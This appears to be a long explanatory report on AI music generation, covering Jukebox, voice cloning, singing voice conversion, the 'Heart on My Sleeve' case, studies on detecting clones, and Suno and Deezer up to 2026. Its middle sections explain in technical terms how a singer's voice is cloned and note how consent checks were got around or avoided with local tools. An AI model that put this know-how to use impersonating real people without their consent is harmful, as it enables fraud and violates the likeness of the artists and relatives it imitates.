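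OpenAI had already argued that training AI systems on copyrighted material is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. It made the argument in its *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection*, after the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public in October 2019 whether copyright law dealt adequately with AI systems that learn from large amounts of such material. Christine Payne, who had created MuseNet and was a co-author of the Jukebox paper, was one of the four people who signed the comment.

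The comment takes the four statutory factors in turn:

- On the purpose of the copying, OpenAI argued that people make songs and books for other people to enjoy, while a training program copies them only to find patterns. It called this use highly transformative.
- On the nature of the works, it said that this factor rarely decides a case.
- On the amount copied, it conceded that training can use nearly all of a work, but argued that what counts is how much of it becomes available to the public.
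- On the market for the works, it argued that authors lose no audience when a machine processes a copy.

OpenAI relied mainly on *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool that showed short extracts. OpenAI considered training even more transformative, because a search tool leads people to existing works while a generative model produces new ones.

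That difference can also count against OpenAI, because a new song in a singer's style may compete with the singer, whereas a search result may help to sell a book. OpenAI's comment largely set aside the copyright status of what models produce. OpenAI said that courts could deal with any infringing output, and that a well-constructed system was unlikely to produce it by accident. It thought that taxation and redistribution would be a more efficient way than copyright to help authors who might lose their livelihoods to non-infringing output. No such scheme existed for the musicians in Jukebox's training data.

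The comment also argued that each work contributes very little to a model. This is plausible for one song among 1.2 million, but less so for a singer's whole catalogue. Jukebox adjusted an artist's embedding only when training on songs labelled with that artist's name, so without those songs, users could not have used the name to control the output.

The comment's musical example was MuseNet, which learned from files of notes that contained no voices. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the company had collected a large set of recorded songs labelled by artist in September 2019, the month before the government asked its question. So OpenAI was already working with recordings that contained voices when it used MuseNet to defend training.

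### Release and first reactions

OpenAI released Jukebox on 30 April 2020, publishing the code, the trained weights and thousands of sample songs under artists' names. Others could use the code and weights to run the model without training it themselves. The named artists included living stars such as Rihanna and Eminem and dead ones such as Elvis Presley, according to The Line of Best Fit.

The Next Web's *This AI creates entire songs complete with music, lyrics, and vocals* (2020) called Jukebox the most impressive music-writing AI its staff had seen and compared it to the networks that transfer a painting's style to another image. The comparison is fair about the result but misleading about the method, because neural style transfer keeps the content of the user's photograph, while Jukebox usually starts with no music. FlowingData found many of the songs listenable but could still tell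 they weren't by the artists.

The best-known sample was a Christmas song about a hot tub in the style of Sinatra. Robertson (2020) thought it could almost pass for a lost demo, although the voice shifted abruptly between keys and sometimes seemed to come from the bottom of a swimming pool. The article's title, *It's the screams of the damned!*, comes from a listener's comment on the song.

OpenAI had picked that song as one of its favourites from a collection of more than 7,000 samples. *Roll Over, Beyoncé* (2020), a newsletter article, reported that many of the samples had poor sound and garbled lyrics, but that there were "more than a few gems" among them. It also anticipated a robotic Elton John who could sing a listener a personal birthday song. A user in 2020 could have tried to make such a song, but would probably have needed several attempts, each taking nine hours per minute of music.

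For Stereogum's *Do Electric Songwriters Dream Of Human Muses?* (2020), the writer found a sample under the name of the singer Marissa Nadler, to whom he was still legally married, and played it to her. She couldn't identify it as any of her songs but said, "I hear my whole soul trapped inside it". She also said it was not better than her own work, because it had no words, emotion or story. This is one singer's reaction to one sample, but it fits what OpenAI's researchers reported, which was a recognisable style without a recognisable song.

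Other musicians worried more about who would control such imitations. The composer Holly Herndon called the technology "Napster²", after the file-sharing service that let people copy recordings without paying. This time, she wrote, people could pirate the artists themselves. The artist Mat Dryhurst told Robertson that it resembled sampling, except that a user could have David Bowie sing anything instead of reusing a recording of his voice. He found this exciting but wanted a way to pay the people whose work had trained the models. OpenAI declined to be interviewed for the article, and several major labels declined to comment.

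### What people made with it

Some users made imitations like those in the demonstrations. Digital Trends featured a version of "City of Stars", from the film *La La Land*, that someone had remade with Jukebox in Sinatra's voice and style.

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan and the composer Jesse Solomon Clark made an album, *Shadow Planet*, by having Jukebox continue music that Clark had recorded. They described the process to Thompson (2021) in *Cowriting an Album With AI*. Clark sent Sloan short passages on cassette. Sloan fed them to Jukebox with some lyrics and a mixture of artists and genres, chose among three or four continuations at a time, and sent the best ones back. Clark then built songs around them, adding drums, other instruments, and the verses and choruses that Jukebox couldn't supply.

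Sloan usually needed 10 to 15 minutes to make five seconds of music, or two to three hours for each minute of music. This was much faster than OpenAI's figure, perhaps because he was choosing among rough versions. He estimated that at most a quarter of the attempts he started ended up on a tape. Clark used about 80% of what he received, so at most a fifth of the attempts reached the album. All the singing came from Jukebox, including a crooner Sloan found by chance and kept by feeding his voice back into the model. Sloan also rewrote the code to look for sounds between those of known artists, because neither man wanted to imitate anyone in particular.

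Daniel Lopatin, who records as Oneohtrix Point Never, used Jukebox on his 2023 album *Again*. He told Bulut, in *How Young Adulthood and AI Shaped Oneohtrix Point Never's New Record*, that Jukebox "fails so majestically that we have to take note of it." He said its sound didn't impress him much, but its strange handling of rhythm and time influenced his arrangements.

Sloan could program, Clark composed for a living, and Lopatin had been releasing records since the 2000s. Journalists are more likely to interview people like them than someone who made a song for a relative and never published it, so these albums are weak evidence of how many beginners used Jukebox. They do show that skilled musicians could work around its faults by discarding most of its output and writing the missing structure themselves, but a beginner would have had to accept the song more or less as Jukebox generated it.

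In Cybernetic Forests' *The Absentees*, the musician behind The Organizing Committee describes how he began running Jukebox through an online notebook in 2020. He cut up its samples, usually about 14 seconds long, and wrote songs around them. He left some tracks unreleased because their beats, based on the hip-hop group Wu-Tang Clan, sounded too much like the group. He felt he was profiting from work taken from Black musicians without their permission, and that they would never benefit from it. He turned to stranger mixtures, such as noise combined with the songs of Françoise Hardy, who he reasoned was already rich enough.

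## How a singer's voice is cloned

Voice cloning copies a singer's voice and leaves the rest to the user, whereas Jukebox could not copy the voice separately from the singer's style. In text-to-speech cloning, the user types words and a model speaks them in the target's voice. In singing voice conversion, someone sings the song and a model replaces that person's timbre with the target's.

For a spoken birthday greeting, text-to-speech cloning is enough. A birthday song usually needs conversion, because typed words contain no tune.

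### Capturing a voice from a few seconds of speech

Jukebox could imitate only the artists in its training data. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) avoids that limit with a speaker encoder, a network that computes an embedding from a recording of any person.

The Google researchers trained the encoder to tell whether two recordings came from the same person, using 36 million short recordings of 18,000 people. Training moved embeddings of the same speaker closer together and embeddings of different speakers further apart, as measured by cosine similarity. For example, if an embedding had only two numbers, and two recordings of one woman gave (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their similarity would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If another person's recording gave (0.8, −0.6), its similarity to the woman's first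 recording would be 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The woman says different things in her two recordings, so the encoder has to rely on what stays the same, which is mostly her voice.

The real embedding has 256 numbers, whether the recording lasts five seconds or five minutes. Two more networks use it to produce speech. A synthesiser converts the typed text into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of frequencies is at each moment. The synthesiser receives the embedding at every step, so the voice can affect every sound. A vocoder then turns the spectrogram into a sound wave. Adding a new person doesn't change the weights of any of the three networks.

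Listeners compared the cloned speech with real recordings and rated the similarity of the speakers from 1 to 5. These are the scores for the cleaner of two collections of recordings:

| Pair of recordings | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 4.67 |
| A real recording and a clone, speaker in the synthesiser's training data | 4.22 |
| A real recording and a clone, new speaker | 3.28 |
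| Real recordings of two people of the same gender | 2.25 |

The clones of new speakers scored a little less than halfway between a stranger's voice and the right person's. Jia and colleagues heard the correct gender, pitch range and resonances, but thought some of each speaker's characteristic rhythm and intonation was missing. Accents were another weakness, because the encoder had been trained only on North American speech and most speakers in this collection were British.

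*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft model that clones a voice by continuing a three-second recording, much as Jukebox could continue the opening of a song. It uses no speaker encoder. A neural codec converts each second of the recording into 75 sets of eight codes, one from each of eight residual codebooks, so three seconds become 1,800 codes. VALL-E then generates the first codebook's codes for the new sentence one at a time, as Jukebox did, basing each on the text and the recording. A second model fills in the other seven codebooks, each in a single pass. Ten seconds of speech therefore take 750 steps and seven passes, instead of the 6,000 steps needed to generate every code one at a time.

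VALL-E speaks a given text in the voice of a recorded sample. It was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. A speaker's voice, room and mood rarely change during a recording, so VALL-E learned to preserve all three, including the echo in a sample and the speaker's anger. Listeners rated its speech 0.93 points higher than the best earlier system's for similarity to the speaker. Its successor, described in *VALL-E 2* (2024), matched human recordings on two standard collections of speech.

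Some later systems can also sing. *When voices can be cloned*, a study of singers' attitudes to the technology, gives the example of NaturalSpeech 2, which was trained on 44,000 hours of audio and can imitate a new voice in speech or song.

### Replacing the voice in a performance

Singing voice conversion starts with a guide vocal, the performance whose timbre the program will replace. Two free, open-source programs with the same basic design, so-vits-svc and RVC (Retrieval-based Voice Conversion), made the method popular with hobbyists.

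If the guide vocal is part of a finished song, a source-separation program such as Spleeter first separates the singing from the instruments. Hobbyists also need to do this to the target singer's recordings, because stars rarely release their vocals without accompaniment.

The conversion program then breaks the guide vocal into parts:

- **Content features** record which speech sound the singer is making, such as an "ah" or an "s". They come from a network trained on a large amount of speech, and they contain little information about who is singing. HuBERT is a network of this kind. Wang and colleagues decided against HuBERT's codes for VALL-E because they discard the speaker's identity, but conversion depends on discarding it.
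- **The pitch curve** gives the frequency of the singer's note at each moment. It includes the melody, the slides between notes and the vibrato.
- **Loudness** over time preserves the places where the singer swells or fades.

Keeping the pitch curve separate preserves the intonation, which the early voice conversion by van den Oord and colleagues lost. It also lets the program change the key:

new frequency = old frequency × 2^(n/12)

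Here n is the number of semitones. Raising a man's 110 Hz note by 12 semitones gives 220 Hz, an octave higher. Shifting every note in the song by the same number of semitones keeps the tune the same.

The last component is a voice model trained on the target's recordings. During training, the program reduces each recording to content, pitch and loudness, and the model learns to rebuild the original sound from them. These inputs contain very little information about timbre, so the model has to store the target's timbre in its weights. When the inputs later come from the user's singing, the model produces sound with the target's timbre, the only one it has learned. Training doesn't require recordings of the user and the target singing the same song. The model's final layers act as the vocoder.

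Content features still contain traces of the guide singer's voice. RVC reduces them by searching the target's training recordings for the moments with the most similar features and mixing those in:

features used = r × target's features + (1 − r) × guide's features

A higher r makes the result sound more like the target, but may slur sounds the target never recorded. A lower r keeps the guide's pronunciation clearer, but leaves more of the guide's voice in the result.

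### What the user still has to supply

| | Jukebox | Text-to-speech cloning | Singing voice conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | User's lyrics | User's text | Guide vocal |
| Melody | Model, steered by the artist's name | None | Guide vocal |
| Timing and phrasing | Model, steered by the artist's name | Model, partly following the sample | Guide vocal |
| Timbre | Model, steered by the artist's name | Sample of the target | Model trained on the target |
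| Accompaniment | Model, steered by the artist's name | None | User |

Timbre is only part of what makes a singer recognisable. *When voices can be cloned* also lists vibrato, register, articulation, phrasing, dynamics and expressive timing, and notes that reproducing the timbre doesn't necessarily reproduce these. In conversion, most of them come from the guide vocal. If the gift-giver sings hesitantly and a little flat, the result will have the same faults in Taylor Swift's timbre. A good mimic will get a much better imitation from the same voice model.

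So voice conversion requires singing ability, which Jukebox had made unnecessary. A user who can't sing can ask a friend to do it or use a vocal from a song service.

### "Heart on My Sleeve"

The most famous cloned song, "Heart on My Sleeve", depended heavily on human skill. An anonymous musician called Ghostwriter977 released it on Spotify, YouTube and other platforms on 4 April 2023, and it became popular after he posted a one-minute excerpt on TikTok on 15 April, according to Perkins Coie's *Nice for What?* (2023). The song appeared to be a duet between Drake and the Weeknd, but neither had taken part or consented.

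Ghostwriter sang the song himself, then used voice-modelling software to transform the recording, according to MusicRadar's *Ghostwriter, the artist behind the viral AI 'fake Drake' song, speaks out*. The voice clones supplied the two stars' timbres. Many listeners assumed that a computer had also written the beat, the lyrics or the melody, but Ghostwriter told Billboard, in an interview reprinted in Radio X's *OK — now Ghostwriter is ready for us* (2023), "It is definitely my songwriting, my production and my voice."

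Ghostwriter's manager described him as a well-known professional songwriter and producer. Ghostwriter said that some songwriters can adapt everything, including their vocal delivery, to the artist they are writing for, and that he wanted to show this off. The lyrics also helped, since the fake Drake mentions the real Drake's collaborators Justin Bieber and 21 Savage, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fake AI-generated Drake/the Weeknd song pulled from streaming services* (2023) noted. The song is therefore good evidence of what a professional could do with voice conversion in 2023, but poor evidence of what a beginner could do.

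The song had more than 15 million views on TikTok, 625,000 plays on Spotify and over 250,000 on YouTube before the official versions disappeared, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI 'fake Drake' track deleted on Spotify, YouTube, TikTok*. Apple Music, Deezer and Tidal removed it during the day on 17 April, and Spotify, YouTube, SoundCloud and TikTok did the same by the end of that evening. Fans had already uploaded their own copies, and the excerpts still on TikTok had over 4 million views in total.

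The reason for the removals is only partly known. Universal Music Group, the label behind both stars, said that training AI on its artists' music violated copyright law. But YouTube told The Verge that it had acted on a copyright notice about a sample in the video (*AI Drake just set an impossible legal trap for Google*, 2023). The sample was reportedly the tag at the start, a spoken signature that the producer Metro Boomin puts on his songs. Perkins Coie describes it as two seconds long and notes that copyright doesn't protect the sound of a voice. The Verge could not establish whether the tag was a real recording or another AI imitation.

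Universal didn't own the song, so, according to a music industry source, it couldn't use YouTube's automatic matching system and had to report copies one by one. It's less clear why Spotify and Apple Music acted. *Fake Drake* (2025), a law review article, reports that a single source told The Verge that Universal had not sent the streaming services formal notices, and that Universal declined at the time to say whether it had. Drake's much-quoted complaint, "This is the final straw A.I.," was about a different clone, in which he appeared to rap Ice Spice's "Munch".

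The division between human and machine came up again when Ghostwriter sought a Grammy nomination. Harvey Mason Jr., who runs the Recording Academy, first said the song was eligible because a human had written it, then said the version with the cloned voices was not. Ghostwriter submitted a version without the cloned voices, and the Academy confirmed that this version would be on the ballot. Ghostwriter's manager expected artists to license their voices eventually, and suggested products such as "a personalized birthday message from your favorite artist".

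### Whether listeners can tell

A synthetic voice can fool listeners about whose voice it is or about whether it is human. A clone may sound just like Drake but still artificial, and a voice that resembles nobody may pass as human.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two short recordings of each person. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The listeners did not know that some of the clips were AI-generated.

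When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same person" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener did so 83.3% of the time. The researchers also used speaker embeddings to find pairs of similar-sounding people. For real recordings of these pairs the median was 11.1%, so the listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

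Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices (guessing would give 50%). About 39% of the clones were judged real, far fewer than were judged to be the right person. The comparison is rough, since different people answered the two questions and only one group was looking for fakes. But it suggests people often hear a strong likeness and also detect something artificial.

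Clones did better in the experiments by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. They made 40 clones with the same service, each from about four minutes of speech. Fifty listeners called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the real voices, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also calculated d′, a measure of how well listeners can tell two things apart:

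d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. For 62% and 58%, the difference is 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.10, which matches the average the researchers reported. A difference of zero would mean that listeners couldn't tell real voices from clones. For synthetic voices that weren't modelled on anyone, the average was 1.30.

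A further experiment played a mix of all three kinds of voice to 50 new listeners. They judged 72% of the real voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the other synthetic voices to be human. The real recordings were the same as before, so their rise from 62% to 72% came from the other voices in the mix. Such a percentage depends on what else the listener hears and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the clone.

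Lavan and colleagues also tested their clones under favourable conditions. They regenerated any clip with an obvious fault and removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, including the real ones. Those sounds might have helped listeners identify the real voices. In the study by Barrington and colleagues, the six clips that every listener classified correctly were all real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and hesitations such as "um".

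Clones are also more convincing when the speech is scripted. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, 30 listeners had a median accuracy of 56.7% on scripted clips and 76.7% on unscripted ones. Practice may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make them better at recognising it.

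All these experiments used speech, so their results should not be applied directly to singing. Converted singing keeps a human performer's timing, and a backing track can hide small faults, but long notes give listeners more time to notice an odd timbre. The listeners in these studies also heard strangers' voices, while a Taylor Swift fan may have heard hers for thousands of hours. The popularity of "Heart on My Sleeve" does not show how many people it fooled, since its makers said they had always labelled it as AI.

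### Checking for the speaker's consent

A cloning service could require evidence of the recorded person's consent. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed six services and found that four took no basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning. When the investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to declare that they had the right to do so, by ticking a box or something similar, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

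The other two services, Resemble AI and Descript, had stronger checks. Resemble AI required users to record the voice live, but NBC News' *AI can steal your voice* reported that the investigators got around this easily. Recording live confirms when the sound reached the microphone but doesn't identify the speaker. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which is harder to fake because few people have said those exact words in public. Even that check can fail if someone has already cloned the voice elsewhere and uses the clone to read the statement.

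Cloned voices are used for fraud as well as unauthorised songs. Justin Brookman told a US Senate subcommittee that scammers had used them to impersonate relatives in trouble, and that the managing director of a British energy company had wired $240,000 after a call that seemed to come from his boss (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). He also acknowledged legitimate uses such as film dubbing, audio editing and narration. A strict consent check would allow most of these, because the speaker can cooperate.

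Two months after the test, Brookman testified to Congress and asked for clearer rules on the responsibilities of companies that make such tools. The companies may have changed their checks since then, so the results describe the services of early 2025 better than those of late 2026. Someone who wants to clone a famous singer can also avoid these checks by running so-vits-svc or RVC on their own computer.

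### What cloning requires and where it fails

| | Commercial speech cloning | Singing conversion with open tools |
|---|---|---|
| User supplies | A short recording and some text | A guide vocal, plus recordings of the target or a ready-made voice model |
| User must know | How to use a website | How to run the software and mix a song, and how to sing or find a singer |
| Wait | Usually seconds or minutes | Often hours to train a voice model, then minutes or less for a song |
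| Cost | Free to $5 in the 2025 test | Free software, but training needs a good graphics card |

Speech cloning takes almost no skill. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a fake message in President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote. Barrington and colleagues report that a magician and hypnotist made it with ElevenLabs for a fee of $150.

Singing conversion is harder, but a ready-made voice model spares the user the longest wait, which is training. Hobbyists share these models online, much as people share LoRAs that imitate illustrators, so a user may never need to work with the singer's recordings.

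Many faults in converted singing arise before the voice model runs. If source separation leaves some piano or backing vocals in the guide, the program may misread the pitch, and the voice can crack or jump an octave. Echo in the guide can blur the words. The voice model causes other faults when the guide includes something missing from its training recordings of the target singer, such as a very high note, a whisper or a scream.

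Accents are difficult too, because the content features carry over much of the guide singer's pronunciation. If a Glaswegian sings the birthday song, the result may have Taylor Swift's timbre but a Glasgow accent.

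## Song services since Jukebox

Jukebox took about nine hours to generate a minute of music. Four years later, *Introducing v3* (Freyberg, 2024) promised Suno users "full, two-minute songs in seconds". Research published in those years shows how developers made song generation faster and easier to control, but Suno and its rival Udio have disclosed little about their own models.

### From 434,000 steps a minute to 3,000

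Jukebox generates about 7,200 codes, one after another, for each second of music. Google's MusicLM, which Andrea Agostinelli and colleagues introduced in January 2023, generates about 625. It first generates 25 codes a second that carry mostly melody, rhythm and longer-term structure, then fills in the sound with 600 codes a second from SoundStream, the residual codec.

Meta's MusicGen, which Jade Copet and colleagues introduced five months later, needs only 50 steps a second. Its codec divides each second into 50 frames and describes each frame with four codes, one from each of four residual codebooks. Each codebook encodes what the previous ones missed, so choosing a frame's four codes at the same moment would mean choosing the second without knowing the first. MusicGen staggers them instead:

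| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook 1 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
| Codebook 2 | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
| Codebook 3 | – | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
| Codebook 4 | – | – | – | Frame 1 | Frame 2 |

From step 4 onwards, the model picks four codes at once, each for a different frame. It picks each frame's coarser codes before its finer ones. A minute of music takes 60 × 50 + 3 = 3,003 steps, compared with about 434,000 for Jukebox. But MusicGen could not have made a birthday song with words, because Meta removed the vocals from its training music.

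Diffusion models work on the whole song at once instead of generating it in order. DiffRhythm, which Ziqian Ning and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts with noise and cleans up the entire song in each round, as an image generator does with a picture. It can produce a song of 4 minutes 45 seconds, with singing, in about ten seconds. Because it works on all the choruses together, it can make them match, which helps it produce the repeating choruses that Jukebox lacked.

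ACE-Step 1.5, an open model from 2026, uses a language model to plan the song and a diffusion model to produce the sound. Its developers report that a full song takes less than two seconds to generate on a data-centre graphics card and less than ten on a good home card.

Some developers still generate songs step by step. YuE, an open model that Ruibin Yuan and colleagues released in 2025, picks one code for the singing and one for the accompaniment at each step, and can generate five minutes of music. It is much slower than the diffusion models, taking about 150 seconds to make 30 seconds of music on a data-centre card. Suno apparently works step by step too. Its chief executive said in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Suno’s Mikey Shulman* that the company had chosen this method over diffusion because it cared more about full songs than crisp clips, but the company has not said whether its current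 models still use it. Neither Suno nor Udio has published its codec, the size of its models or the number of steps a song takes.

### Descriptions instead of a list of artists

Jukebox users had to choose from the artists and genres that OpenAI had labelled, whereas MusicLM accepts any description, such as "a calm violin melody over a distorted guitar riff". It relies on MuLan, a pair of networks that Google trained to produce similar embeddings for a piece of music and a matching description, much as CLIP does for pictures and captions.

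Few recordings come with a good written description, so during training MusicLM receives MuLan's embedding of the recording itself and learns to produce music that fits it. When someone types a request, the program supplies MuLan's embedding of the text instead. The model can follow the request because MuLan gives similar embeddings to a description and the kind of music it describes.

MusicLM's vocals were not intelligible. YuE, DiffRhythm and ACE-Step take lyrics as well as a description or other indication of style, so the user can choose the words and roughly how the song sounds.

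Suno's current models, v6, accept text, audio, images and video, and can change one section or one word of a finished song. Shulman gives the example of replacing "love" with "light" in a lyric. A user making the birthday song can correct a relative's name without losing a tune they like.

### What a filter on artists' names removes

In a July 2026 statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*, Suno said its filters "block or prevent" the use of artist, song and album names in requests. In a court filing in November, it said that the service translates a name into descriptive tags. For example, "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock", according to Klein (2026) in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. Both descriptions may be accurate if "block" means that the name never reaches the music model.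 But a translation is much easier for the user than a refusal, because it supplies the description of the band.

Suno also says that it does not use artists' names as labels in training. If so, its models have no equivalent of the Sinatra embedding in Jukebox. But they can still learn an artist's style, because the style is in the recordings. A description leads to a mixture of the artists whose music fits it:

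p(music | description) = Σ p(artist | description) × p(music | artist, description)

The sum covers every artist in the training data. The model never calculates it and needs no information about who the artists are, but a model that has learned its training data well will behave roughly as if it had calculated the sum.

Suppose 10,000 training songs fit the description "country pop" and one singer recorded 50 of them. Her songs are only 0.5% of the matches, so her style will hardly show in the result. Now suppose the user also asks for a particular decade, a banjo, a bright young female voice and diary-like lyrics. If only 60 songs fit all of that and 45 are hers, her share rises to 75%, and the result will probably sound a lot like her.

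Three broad tags could describe hundreds of bands besides Duran Duran, so the filter protects artists with a common sound better than those with an unusual one. It also protects artists less well from users who know music, because they can put back much of what the tags left out by describing the drum sound and the singer's register.

A group of musicians suing Suno say that the filter doesn't work. According to *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026), they allege that v6 still accepts their names, and that a request naming the salsa bandleader Willie Colón produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno maintains that its current models turn names into general descriptions. The trombone salsa is consistent with both accounts, because a fair description of Colón's music would also produce it. The lyrics are harder to reconcile with Suno's account,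 since they suggest that the part of the system that writes the words received his name. They don't show that the part that generates the sound received it too.

Users can also upload a recording to convey a style without describing it in words. Suno screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use, but has not published error rates for this screening or for the name filter.

### The licensed models

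Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026 and retired its earlier models, as it had agreed to do when it settled a lawsuit by Warner. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, told Music Business Worldwide that Suno had trained v6 from scratch on data that included nothing from Universal or Sony (*Suno launches v6 AI music models*, 2026). Warner chose which of its music to hand over. Neither Suno nor Warner has disclosed whether artists could opt out (Boisvert, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*, 2026).

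If Brody is right, v6 should be worse at imitating Taylor Swift, who releases her albums through Universal. It could still approximate her sound from music by the many singers she has influenced. Universal and Sony dispute his account and argue in a new lawsuit that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

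Brody said much of the improvement in v6 came from research and tuning, not from the training music. Suno makes two versions of each song and records signs of which one the user prefers, and part of the tuning uses this data. Such tuning could make songs more pleasant in general, but it would do little to replace missing recordings of a particular singer. Suno says the user data in v6 consists of these preferences, not uploaded audio, although its terms of service allow it to train on what users submit.

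What a user may do with a song now depends mainly on whether they can download it. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* sets out the limits that took effect on 3 September:

| Plan | Downloads | Permitted use of downloaded songs |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 7 in total | Personal |
| Pro | 20 a month | Personal or commercial |
| Premier | 60 a month | Personal or commercial |

Users on every plan can still play their songs on Suno and share links to them, and paying subscribers can buy more downloads. A free account is enough to make one birthday song and download it to play at a party. Udio doesn't allow downloads, so songs made there have to stay on its platform.

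Suno transfers any rights it has in a song to the paying subscriber who made it, but does not promise that the song has copyright protection. Constantin reports that subscribers may be able to release songs to other streaming services through the distributors Believe and TuneCore. As recently as April, Believe was blocking music made with Suno.

Suno said in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that the limits make it harder for bad actors to export music in bulk. They probably stop one person from exporting thousands of songs on a cheap plan. They do much less to limit the total, because two million subscribers with 20 downloads each could still export 40 million songs a month. Premier subscribers have no download limit in Suno Studio, the company's editing software.

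### How the services compare with Jukebox

| | Jukebox, 2020 | Suno, 2026 | ACE-Step 1.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User supplies | An artist's name, a genre and lyrics | A description, with optional lyrics, audio, images or video | A description and lyrics |
| User must know | How to run research code | How to describe a song | How to install software |
| Wait | About nine hours per minute of music | "Seconds" in 2024; no figure for v6 | Under ten seconds per song on a good home card |
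| Cost | Free software, but a powerful graphics card | Free, or $8 to $30 a month | Free software, but a graphics card |

Suno says v6 is faster than earlier versions but doesn't say how long a song takes. The wait also depends on demand. According to *Start making music for free*, a pricing page Suno published before v6, free users shared a queue, while subscribers had priority and could make up to ten songs at once.

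The same page listed the Pro plan at $8 a month and Premier at $24, both billed yearly. Music Business Worldwide reported that the plans cost $10 and $30 when billed monthly. A subscriber who generates the full allowance of 500 songs on Pro or 2,000 on Premier therefore pays 1.2 to 2 cents per song. Each downloaded song costs 40 to 50 cents on either plan. Most people will pay more per song because they won't use up their allowance.

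Suno is far easier to use than Jukebox and produces cleaner songs with a proper chorus, but it gives the user less control over whom to imitate. A Jukebox user could type "Frank Sinatra" and get something like his voice, while the voice in a Suno song isn't modeled on a particular singer the user chose.

### How many people use them, and who listens

Suno says that more than 100 million people have used its service and more than two million pay for it, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). The larger number includes everyone who has ever tried the service, so it gives little indication of how many kept making songs.

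The best figures on what happens to AI-generated songs come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has used its own software to detect them since early 2025. In July 2026, AI-generated tracks made up more than half of a day's uploads for the first time (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*). By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and they exceeded half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

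Fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads many tracks and has software play them to collect royalties. Spreading the plays over thousands of tracks makes the fraud harder to notice, and AI makes the tracks almost free to produce. If 85% still applied, genuine listening to AI music would be only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. Deezer withholds royalties for the streams it identifies as fraudulent.

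Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits when AI music looks like a large problem. Its figures leave out songs that people made with some help from AI and songs that never reach a streaming service, such as a birthday song sent to a relative as a link.

### Labels on AI music

Deezer began labelling AI-generated music in June 2025. It also keeps such tracks out of its recommendations and edited playlists, and plans to let users hide them from search results before the end of 2026. In July it announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud or left unplayed for months.

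Other platforms have chosen different rules. Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would show how a track used AI, based on what the artist's label or distributor declares. These disclosures can cover partial uses, such as AI vocals on a human composition, but their accuracy depends on honest declarations. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or largely by AI in January 2026.

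*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported in November 2026 that 80% of 9,000 people polled by Ipsos in eight countries wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among Americans, 37% called AI a valuable tool for helping musicians, down 17 percentage points from a year earlier, while 61% of Brazilians considered it valuable for making music.

Of the streaming users in the survey, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October and found at least one such track in nearly 57% of them. The two groups were different people, and a large library could easily include one such track, but many listeners are evidently wrong about what they have saved.

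### Whether listeners can tell

The most quoted evidence comes from the first Deezer and Ipsos survey, in November 2025, which also covered 9,000 people in the same eight countries. Each person heard three songs, two made by AI and one by humans, without being told which was which. Deezer reported that 97% couldn't tell the difference.

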